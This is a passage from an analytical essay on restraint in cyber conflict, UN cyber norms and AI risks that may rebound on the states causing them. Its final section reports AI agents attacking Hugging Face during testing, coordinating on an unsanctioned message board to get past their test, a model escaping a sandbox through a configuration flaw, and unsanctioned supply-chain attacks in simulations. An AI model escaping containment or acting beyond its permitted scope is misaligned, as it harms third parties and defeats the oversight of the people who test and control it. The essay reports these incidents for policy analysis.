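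The operations also achieved little. Only 11, or 4 per cent, seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 involved other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

The dataset can include only operations that became public, and some retaliation may also have been secret. A more serious problem for studying restraint is that it leaves out attacks that governments considered and rejected. A low rate of escalation could mean that states fear one another, or that most operations are too mild to be worth answering.

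Borghard and Lonergan favour an explanation based on the tools themselves. To damage a well-defended system, an attacker needs a way in, which may take months or years to find, and code written for that system. A government that wants to retaliate in a crisis may have neither. The victim can also block the way in with an update. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.

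Even a successful cyber attack may do too little harm to escalate a conflict. In 2015 an attack attributed to Russia cut off power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, with no reported casualties. Borghard and Lonergan compare this with Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without electricity in 2012, some for weeks. About 50 people died as a result of the long power cuts. A cyber attack as destructive as that storm would be terrible, but an ordinary bombing campaign can easily kill more people.

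Attackers also have a reason to hold back their best tools. Attacking a network reveals the way in, so the attacker can no longer use it for spying or save it for a more important occasion. And because the damage is usually limited, the victim seldom has a good reason to respond with armed force. Borghard and Lonergan know of only two cases of armed force in response to hacking, neither against a state: an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019.

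These arguments describe carefully tailored attacks better than worms. WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage without needing a separate way into each victim's network. However, neither led to war, which supports the claim that even cyber attacks this damaging do not provoke the reaction that bombs do.

### How people respond in surveys and war games

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested that reaction on almost 1,100 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. Respondents read about an attack on American infrastructure, and the researchers varied the method of attack and the harm it did. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent supported air strikes in return if it was a cyber attack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear.

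The means of attack therefore mattered even when the number of deaths was similar. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands, since none has happened. If so, the reluctance could disappear after the first one. 42 per cent is also still a large minority. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally support answering a cyber attack with another, but support stronger responses as deaths and economic damage rise. The two findings are compatible, since a cyber attack may provoke less anger than a bombing with the same death toll, and that anger may still grow with the toll.

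Jensen and David Banks ran war games with more than 100 military officers and students (The Monkey Cage, 2018). In a crisis between China and the United States in the South China Sea, players often tried to de-escalate and rarely launched cyber attacks. They then put a similar crisis to 800 people in an online survey. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose offensive cyber operations. In a separate survey about conflict within a country, respondents chose cyber escalation 35 per cent of the time for authoritarian governments and 18 per cent for democracies.

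Jensen and Banks read these results as restraint, but unfamiliarity could also explain them. A player who does not know what a cyber attack will do may choose sanctions because they are easier to understand. None of these studies tested whether people held back because the attack might spread to their own country.

Misunderstandings are more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) warns that a state might mistake spying on its nuclear command systems for preparations to disable them, and might fire early for fear of losing its weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined such dangers in a war game with 580 players. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons, but those who had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear forces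 were more inclined to attack those forces. A weapon's owner can therefore be more restrained when unsure of the weapon than when confident in it.

### Holding back, or having no use for it

In many cases, the absence of cyberattacks has causes other than restraint. A government may be unable to get into its rival's power grid, or it may be hiding in the grid's networks to gather intelligence until it has a reason to attack.

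Early in the Obama administration, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, report that the government shelved the plan after diplomacy succeeded. Although the United States had the ability to attack, concern about spillover does not seem to have influenced the decision to shelve the plan, so Nitro Zeus is poor evidence for self-deterrence.

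In other cases, a cyber attack is the restrained option. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed an attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian aircraft, traffic overwhelmed the websites of Turkish state banks and government offices, but Russia did not attack Turkey with missiles. States used cyber operations in these cases because they expected them to do little harm. The low level of escalation therefore partly reflects when governments choose to use cyber operations.

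In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) accept that cyber operations relieve pressure in fairly calm times, but doubt that they will in a severe crisis. Cyber tools work best by surprise, so a state that expects war has a reason to use them early. They add that cyber conflict has grown steadily worse even without direct retaliation. The central American cyber force had no members in 1988, 25 in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and states' attacks also became more damaging over those decades.

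A larger force does not prove escalation, since it may be used more for defense than for attack. But their main objection is hard to answer with the data from 2000 to 2016, because few of the rivals it covers were close to war. Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, has noted for the Atlantic Council that scholars only recently began to move away from assuming that cyber operations are dangerously escalatory. The wars since then are a better test of the new view.

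### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran's recent conduct fits Perkovich and Levite's prediction that commanders would worry less about unpredictable code in open war. The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026) reports figures from Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate. He counted about 1,600 Iranian attacks in June 2025, when the two countries were fighting, and 4,800 after the United States and Israel began a new offensive in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattacks on Israel have nearly tripled cyber chief says* reports that the targets included law practices and accounting firms as well as critical infrastructure. Because the count includes so many small targets, the increase does not necessarily mean more damage. The figures also come from one side in the war.

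The attacks also seem to have become more severe. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026), reported that Iran was attacking a wider range of targets and had begun to cause physical harm. It attributed the change both to greater willingness and to better use of tools such as AI. If Iran had always wanted to do such damage but lacked the ability, its earlier caution was not restraint. If it already had the ability, the war removed a reason to hold back, since a country already under air attack has less to fear from retaliation.

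Iran has also threatened to cause spillover. In August 2026 it warned of hacking and cuts to the global internet if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). The warning came after cyber attacks on American water systems. The threat has force because damage to the global internet would hurt many countries outside the war. It would probably hurt Iran less than most, because the government has repeatedly cut its own population off from the internet.

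Some British analysts now ask whether careful states are putting themselves at a disadvantage. Britain has promised that its cyber operations will be precise, accountable and calibrated. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos argue that this commitment may prevent Britain from fighting an effective cyber campaign in wartime. Another chapter argues that Russia and China also accept constraints, though to preserve deniability and control the story rather than to protect bystanders, and that a democracy can gain from being trusted. The dispute is about law and reputation (*N* in the inequality) far more than the risk of code returning to harm Britain.

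War between nuclear powers remains the least tested case. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, cautioned that nobody had seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. India and Pakistan later fought for four days in May 2025. Hackers attacked websites on both sides, and India denied reports that Pakistan had shut down much of its power grid. Neither government is known to have carried out a cyber attack that did serious damage, but that may be because the missiles and drones they were using were more effective.

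## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace

In December 2015 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Viasat all came later, so the norms did not end serious attacks. They may still have made such attacks rarer or increased the consequences for the attacker, depending on how other governments respond when a state breaks the norms.

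### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998, with a resolution warning that states could use information and communications technologies (ICTs) to threaten international stability. The Assembly then passed the work to small groups of government experts, who could issue a report only if all agreed. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the results. In 2010 the experts agreed on little except that states lacked a shared understanding of the norms. By 2013 they accepted that international law applies to cyberspace. In June 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, agreed on the eleven norms.

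Under the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the norms forbid nothing that international law otherwise allows. They set expectations against which other states can judge a government's activities and intentions. This modest role made it easier for rivals to agree. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the American government won the norms it wanted on critical infrastructure in the negotiation.

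The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all member states to be guided by it. But Iran and Cuba, which had no expert in the 20-country group, later questioned whether the norms were legitimate.

The next expert group ended without a report in June 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. The Assembly then created another expert group, backed by the United States, and a parallel working group, proposed by Russia, that any member state could join. Both groups reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021, and the expert group added guidance on how to carry them out.

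A second working group met from 2021 to 2025, and delegations spoke more than 800 times on norms alone. Kastelic finds that one dispute ran through all eleven sessions. Russia, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and a few others wanted new rules, preferably in a binding treaty. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced capabilities. The United States, Canada, Germany and others replied that the real problem was states ignoring the norms they already had. South Africa, Brazil and Singapore saw no reason to choose between the two.

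The Western argument has some merit, because a government that ignores a norm might ignore a treaty too, and hidden code would be even harder for inspectors to detect than a hidden germ programme. But it does not address the complaint about legitimacy, which matters because a state that helped write a rule has one less excuse for breaking it.

The working group finished in July 2025 by reaffirming the eleven norms and adding none. Its final report "broke little new ground", according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026). Hurel is more positive in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, pointing out that the working group, unlike the expert groups, gave every member state a seat, and that the norms had become central to the UN's approach.

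States also agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Its first substantive plenary met in New York on 20–24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's summary of the meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, lists two thematic groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states to protect it. Delegates described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds software flaws faster and lets less capable attackers do more. Some states had objected to admitting particular outside organisations, and other delegations said these objections deprived the talks of expertise. Because the forum is permanent, the Assembly no longer has to negotiate a successor every few years, but members still disagree about whether it should produce new law.

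### What the norms ask of states

The norm on critical infrastructure covers services such as electricity, water and hospitals. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure", or that "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such infrastructure to serve the public.

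On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, the attack attributed to Russia cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. It is hard to think of a clearer case, because the attackers meant to turn off the power and the victims were civilians.

Even so, a government can argue in several ways that the norm does not apply to what it did. The norm covers only acts that already violate international law, and states disagree about what that law requires. Britain, for instance, has said it sees no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, while France thinks an intrusion can break such a rule. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on these questions.

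The word "intentionally" is another weakness. NotPetya's attackers clearly meant to harm Ukraine, but they could say they never meant to stop Maersk's ships. The wording on impairing infrastructure may cover unintended effects, but the text is unclear. A norm limited to intended damage would not cover most spillover. The Viasat attack raises a different problem, because Ukraine's armed forces used the network and the law of war allows attacks on military targets.

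The norm may not cover hackers who prepare an attack without carrying it out. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. In 2023 and 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in networks that run American power, water and transport, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a future war. China denied it. Neither operation had caused a blackout, so neither clearly broke the norm, although either would alarm a government that discovered it.

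Under another norm, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" by criminals and other private groups for cyber operations that break international law. This eases the problem of attribution, since the victim only has to show where the attackers are and that the government knows about them, not that the government ordered the attack. A related norm is that states should respond when another state asks for help stopping an attack on its critical infrastructure.

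The United States tried this approach after May 2021, when criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the east coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the hackers were in Russia and its government had some responsibility to deal with them. In June he gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. The following January, Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang at the request of the United States, and an American official said one of them was behind the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. The two governments could discuss the norm, but Russia acted on it only while it wanted something from the United States.

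States should also not harm the information systems of another country's emergency response teams, which help victims of cyber attacks, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. This rule is a little like the protection of medics in war. Attackers give up relatively little by leaving such teams alone, and every state may need them one day. Lamberth and Scharre judge that a limit of this kind is more likely to succeed than one on attacking power grids, which have obvious military value.

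### Attribution and penalties after NotPetya

The norms contain no penalties, so states that want to punish a breach must do it themselves. They usually begin by publicly naming the culprit. Under one of the eleven norms, they should first consider "all relevant information", including how hard it is to identify the attacker. This is sensible, because attackers can plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in February 2018 left clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

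Governments responded to NotPetya in stages over more than two and a half years. On 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military, and several allies supported them. In March the US Treasury cited NotPetya among its reasons for sanctioning 19 people and five Russian organisations, including the GRU, the military intelligence service. The European Union used its new cyber sanctions for the first time in July 2020, freezing the assets of a GRU unit it held responsible for NotPetya. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six of the unit's officers over NotPetya, the attack on the Olympics and other operations.

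Sanctions freeze assets and forbid business dealings, so they hurt most when the target keeps money abroad or wants to trade. Military hackers often do neither, and the United States had already sanctioned the GRU in 2016 for interfering in its presidential election. Sanctions for NotPetya therefore added little to the punishment, *P*. The indictment made travel abroad risky for the six officers, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. The indictment's main value may have been as evidence. It named individuals and described their work, which made the accusation harder to dismiss and showed other hackers that they might not stay anonymous.

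The political scientist Martha Finnemore and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis argue that accusations can also build norms, because an accuser has to explain what the other state did wrong. The accusers missed much of that opportunity in 2018. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and Britain said it showed disregard for Ukraine's sovereignty, but neither statement cited any of the eleven norms.

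These penalties did not stop the GRU. The unit behind NotPetya tried again to cut off Ukrainian electricity in April 2022. But in June, Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, reported that Russia had been careful to confine its destructive programs to particular networks inside Ukraine. The change suggests that Russia did not want another NotPetya. Fear of drawing NATO countries into the war explains this caution at least as well as the sanctions or the norms do. The attack on Viasat showed that the caution had limits.

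### The American and Chinese pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi made a narrower promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted similar language that November.

The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the agency that manages its civil service. American officials suspected China, but many regarded the theft as the kind of intelligence work their own agencies also did. They objected to stealing designs and trade secrets to help companies, which the United States said it never did.

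China made the pledge under pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for such theft, and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to impose them.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the number of networks it had seen Chinese groups break into had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year earlier, so the pledge cannot have caused it, though the indictments might have.

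FireEye suggested several other causes of the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have made it harder for soldiers to steal secrets for companies on the side. Security firms and journalists had also exposed Chinese operations, giving hackers a reason to change their methods. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline may reflect better hiding as work moved from the army to more skilful civilian spies.

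A combination of these causes fits the evidence better than any one alone. China had its own reasons to bring its hackers under control, American threats gave it another, and the pledge let Xi avoid sanctions by promising something he was already partly doing. The pledge may also have kept intrusions low for a time, but FireEye's figures cannot show how long they would have stayed low without it.

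By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the United States charged two Chinese nationals with working for China's security ministry to steal from companies through the firms that managed those companies' computer systems. Prosecutors said this campaign had begun by 2014, so some theft had probably continued throughout. China denied the accusations.

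The two governments were then in a trade war, so the threat of further economic penalties had lost much of its force. China also had less of a good relationship to protect. The United States could not threaten to retaliate in kind, as countries had under the gas bans of the Second World War, because it said it had never done any commercial spying. It had to find some other punishment, and each option had political drawbacks.

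### Persistent engagement

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a strategy called persistent engagement. Its operators would work continuously in foreign networks, disrupting hostile operations at their source instead of relying on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. Around the congressional elections that November, they reportedly cut off internet access for a company in St Petersburg that had spread political disinformation in the United States.

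The strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. They argue that nuclear deterrence succeeds if nothing happens, but that states in cyberspace are in constant contact and gain advantages through many small operations. Few of these operations are worth a war, so threats of punishment cannot stop them. Fischerkeller and Harknett instead expect states to learn limits by seeing which operations a rival tolerates and which it disrupts. Schelling had described similar tacit bargaining between armies. On this view, norms develop from what states do, and diplomats at the UN can at best write them down.

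People who put more faith in diplomacy object that cyber operations are a poor way to communicate. A government that finds intruders in its power grid cannot tell whether they are watching, sending a warning or preparing to attack. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, warned in 2019 that rivals might answer persistent engagement by becoming more aggressive. Experience may also lead states to accept dangerous practices. If two states put code in each other's infrastructure and neither retaliates, both may come to regard this as normal, although it leaves civilians at greater risk in a crisis.

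Neither approach has a strong record. States repeatedly reaffirmed the UN norms while attacks continued, and the Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure came to light five years after persistent engagement began. Supporters of persistent engagement can reply that things might have been worse without it, but diplomats can say the same about the norms.

The two methods are also partly compatible. A state that disrupts an operation can say which norm the operation broke, and the victim of a breach can cite a text that the attacker's own government accepted. In both cases, somebody has to act on the norm. Writing about the European Union, Pawlak (2026) argues in *A UN Effect?* that the norms improve security only if governments carry them out. The main disagreement is over whether continuous intrusion weakens the norms it is supposed to enforce. That depends on whether operators leave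 civilian services alone, which outsiders can seldom check.

### Which norms could apply to military AI

States held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says a permanent forum could be created but warns that the great powers are reluctant to write norms together. Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), which UNIDIR published in September, draws lessons for military AI from the cyber talks. It looks for areas where the two subjects overlap and for ways to encourage cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Rice and Lindsey Curtet's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) had already proposed cyber policy as a blueprint for governing AI risks more broadly.

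Several of the eleven norms would need little change to cover AI. The norm on critical infrastructure concerns the damage, so it already covers a cyber attack by an AI system. States have also agreed to encourage the reporting of software flaws and to try to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. Both commitments suit AI because many armed forces may build on the same few models, and a flaw or deliberately hidden behaviour in one model could affect every force that uses it.

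The advice to weigh all the evidence before responding to an incident would matter even more with autonomous systems. When an autonomous drone crosses a border, its owner may be obvious, but the other side still has to work out whether a commander ordered the flight or a system error caused it.

The 2015 norm's reference to intention would work poorly for military AI. A government could truthfully say that it never intended what its AI system did, and a norm with the same wording might then excuse it. States would need a norm that also covers recklessness, such as deploying a system without adequate testing or without a reliable way to stop it.

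## Which AI dangers would rebound on the state that caused them

Like weapons, AI dangers differ in how much of their harm falls on the state responsible. The table sorts five dangers by who would be hurt and gives the stage at which each begins. The stage matters because a government that fears only the use of a system can still build it, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

| Danger | Who would be hurt | How predictable the spread is | Where the danger lies | Self-deterrence |
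|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Possibly everyone, including the developer's own country | Very unpredictable | Development, including testing | Strong if leaders believe the risk |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Possibly every country | Unpredictable once people infect each other | Use, or release of a model that helps others | Strong for most states if leaders believe the risk |
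| Autonomous cyber operation that spreads | Anyone with the same software | Depends on the design and on how much the system decides for itself | Mostly use | Moderate, but weak for poorly connected states |
| Released model weights | Whoever the misusers attack | Unpredictable, and nobody can recall the weights | Release | Weak to moderate |
| Decisive military lead | The rival | Fairly predictable, because the harm is deliberate | Development and use | Almost none |

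One system can create several of these dangers at once, so a government may have strong reasons both to build it and to fear it.

### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when roughly 700 of them attacked a real AI company, Hugging Face, over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, looking for ways to get past the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports these findings from METR, a research institute that investigated.

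Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI was only testing these agents, so the danger began before anyone put them to work. A government cannot avoid such an accident just by keeping a system in the laboratory. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. The problem extends beyond American companies. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese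 company Moonshot used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during tests in Britain, although it did no direct harm.

Whether this danger would restrain a government depends on how bad the disaster could be. Suppose a botnet did $500 billion of damage, spread across countries in proportion to their economies. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would lose $125 billion. If its leaders put the chance at one in ten, their expected loss would be $12.5 billion. They would still go ahead if they expected AI to add even 1 per cent, or about $300 billion, to a single year's American output.

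If a loss of control killed everyone, *s* would be small, because Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population, but the United States would lose all its people. The share matters only in combination with the total harm. Leaders who saw a real chance of such a disaster would have an overwhelming reason to stop, unless they thought a rival would cause it anyway. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so leaders' decisions would depend heavily on which experts they believed.

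### Pandemics

A state that used AI to design a contagious disease could not be confident of keeping it away from its own people, a problem that earlier germ warfare planners also faced. Doctors first identified Covid-19 in China, and it went on to kill more than a million Americans. AI might weaken this restraint if it helped a state prepare a vaccine in secret before an attack.

How much AI adds depends on who is using it. Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a weapon takes knowledge, but also laboratories, equipment, materials and specialists with practical experience. Most individuals lack these, and even a well-funded group can fail, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin weapons in the early 1990s. A state may already have everything it needs, and AI could then speed up its work.

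Self-deterrence would do little to stop a cult that wanted to end the world. It could still influence a government that has no interest in germ weapons but whose companies publish AI models that might help such a group. A resulting pandemic could reach that government's own citizens, so it has a selfish reason to check what the models can do. The British government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its research includes chemistry and biology.

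### Cyber operations that run themselves

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it left none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April the most AISI could say of any model was that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

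GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

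The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since the models may be able to do more than the test required.

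*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, was less alarming. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the difference. The public version is also harder to misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that controlled the model could remove that protection.

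These results weaken Borghard and Lonergan's argument that past cyber conflict was mild because it takes a long time to find a way into a well-defended network. If an AI system can find one in a day, more states will be able to attack when they want to, and some of what looked like restraint may disappear.

AI could either reduce or increase spillover. A government could use it to write code with better checks on its target, like those in Stuxnet, so that less of the damage reached bystanders or its own country. But an agent that finds its own way to a goal may attack systems that nobody chose as targets. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations rely on, which is how NotPetya began. A well-connected country would have good reason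 to fear an agent that did this on its own initiative, much more than North Korea would.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer correct or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive.

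The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail the best private ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Open models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do so at the same pace, defenders will have only months to prepare for attackers with GPT-6.2 Astra's current skills.

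Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot control where people who misuse it do harm. Some governments tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners, and they might expect to bear little of the damage. But anyone can download the weights, including criminals who would attack the country that released them. The harm a release adds also depends on which models are already public. If a rival has published an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost nobody.

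Moonshot has held back part of a model's abilities while still publishing the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights and described the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, but The Decoder notes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with them.

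Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing the material may remain effective for longer than a safeguard that users can bypass, although anyone with the weights could train the model on it.

### A decisive military lead

A country with a decisive lead in military AI might be able to disable a rival's weapons or dictate terms to it. The rival would bear almost all the harm, so *s* would be close to zero, and the leading country could gain a very large advantage. Its rivals would have a strong reason not to fall behind and might consider sabotage.

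In the payoff model, such a prize can weaken self-deterrence considerably. If a state gained 40 instead of 10 by using the technology alone, and lost 50 instead of 20 by falling behind, it would have to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm to hold back when no rival was using the technology, and about 56 per cent when a rival was. Hardly any country would bear that much of the harm from a worldwide disaster. But if the disaster were ten times worse, the thresholds would fall to 4 per cent and just under 6 per cent.

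An expert who persuades a president that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful raises the president's estimate of both the damage it could do and the advantage a country could gain by building it first. The warning encourages restraint only if the president also comes to believe that the country that builds it first could lose control of it.

### Companies that slow themselves down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown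 what a group of agents could do.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination may be illegal without it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not propose to stop training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

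OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development after the July attack, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it even from internal use. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

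These decisions are good evidence of what some well-informed people believe, because delays cost their companies money. They are weaker evidence of what governments would do. Courts, customers and regulators can punish a company for an accident, but nobody has comparable power over a major state. A company that delays a product loses sales, whereas a government may think that delay risks defeat in a war. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. A government can, however, slow all its domestic companies at once, so that none loses ground to another at home.

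Anthropic had already acknowledged that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, as Downes (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Downes also doubts that Amodei's measures address the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for a slower race is ahead in it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the proposal was probably an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

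Governments had not reached the same agreement as the companies. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes policymakers worldwide as struggling to find a consensus, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. The White House later moved some way towards the proposal. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged AI companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

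### Whether the danger is real and rivals would respond

Sceptics argue that warnings about AI are exaggerated, and that a country that acts on them will lose its lead. Frost thinks overstating the risks can damage policy as much as understating them. She expects China and Russia to keep developing AI regardless of what Western countries do, and to use it for espionage, cyber warfare and other military purposes. She notes that the danger from an AI agent depends heavily on its permissions. An agent without passwords or access to outside networks can do far less harm, so developers can reduce the risk without building less capable systems.

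The evidence gives the sceptics some support, since the attack on Hugging Face did little damage and AISI's test had no defenders. But permissions work only if people set them correctly. A configuration flaw let Kimi K3 onto the internet, and AISI, whose job is to test dangerous systems, made a setup error in its most carefully built network. Axios also reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

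The claim that rivals will not slow down is harder to dismiss. Berkowitz found no comparable change of mind in China that September. Moonshot's decision on training data shows that a Chinese company will sometimes limit what its models learn, but not that the Chinese government would give up a military advantage. Barnett agrees that a state risks falling behind if it slows down alone, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification.

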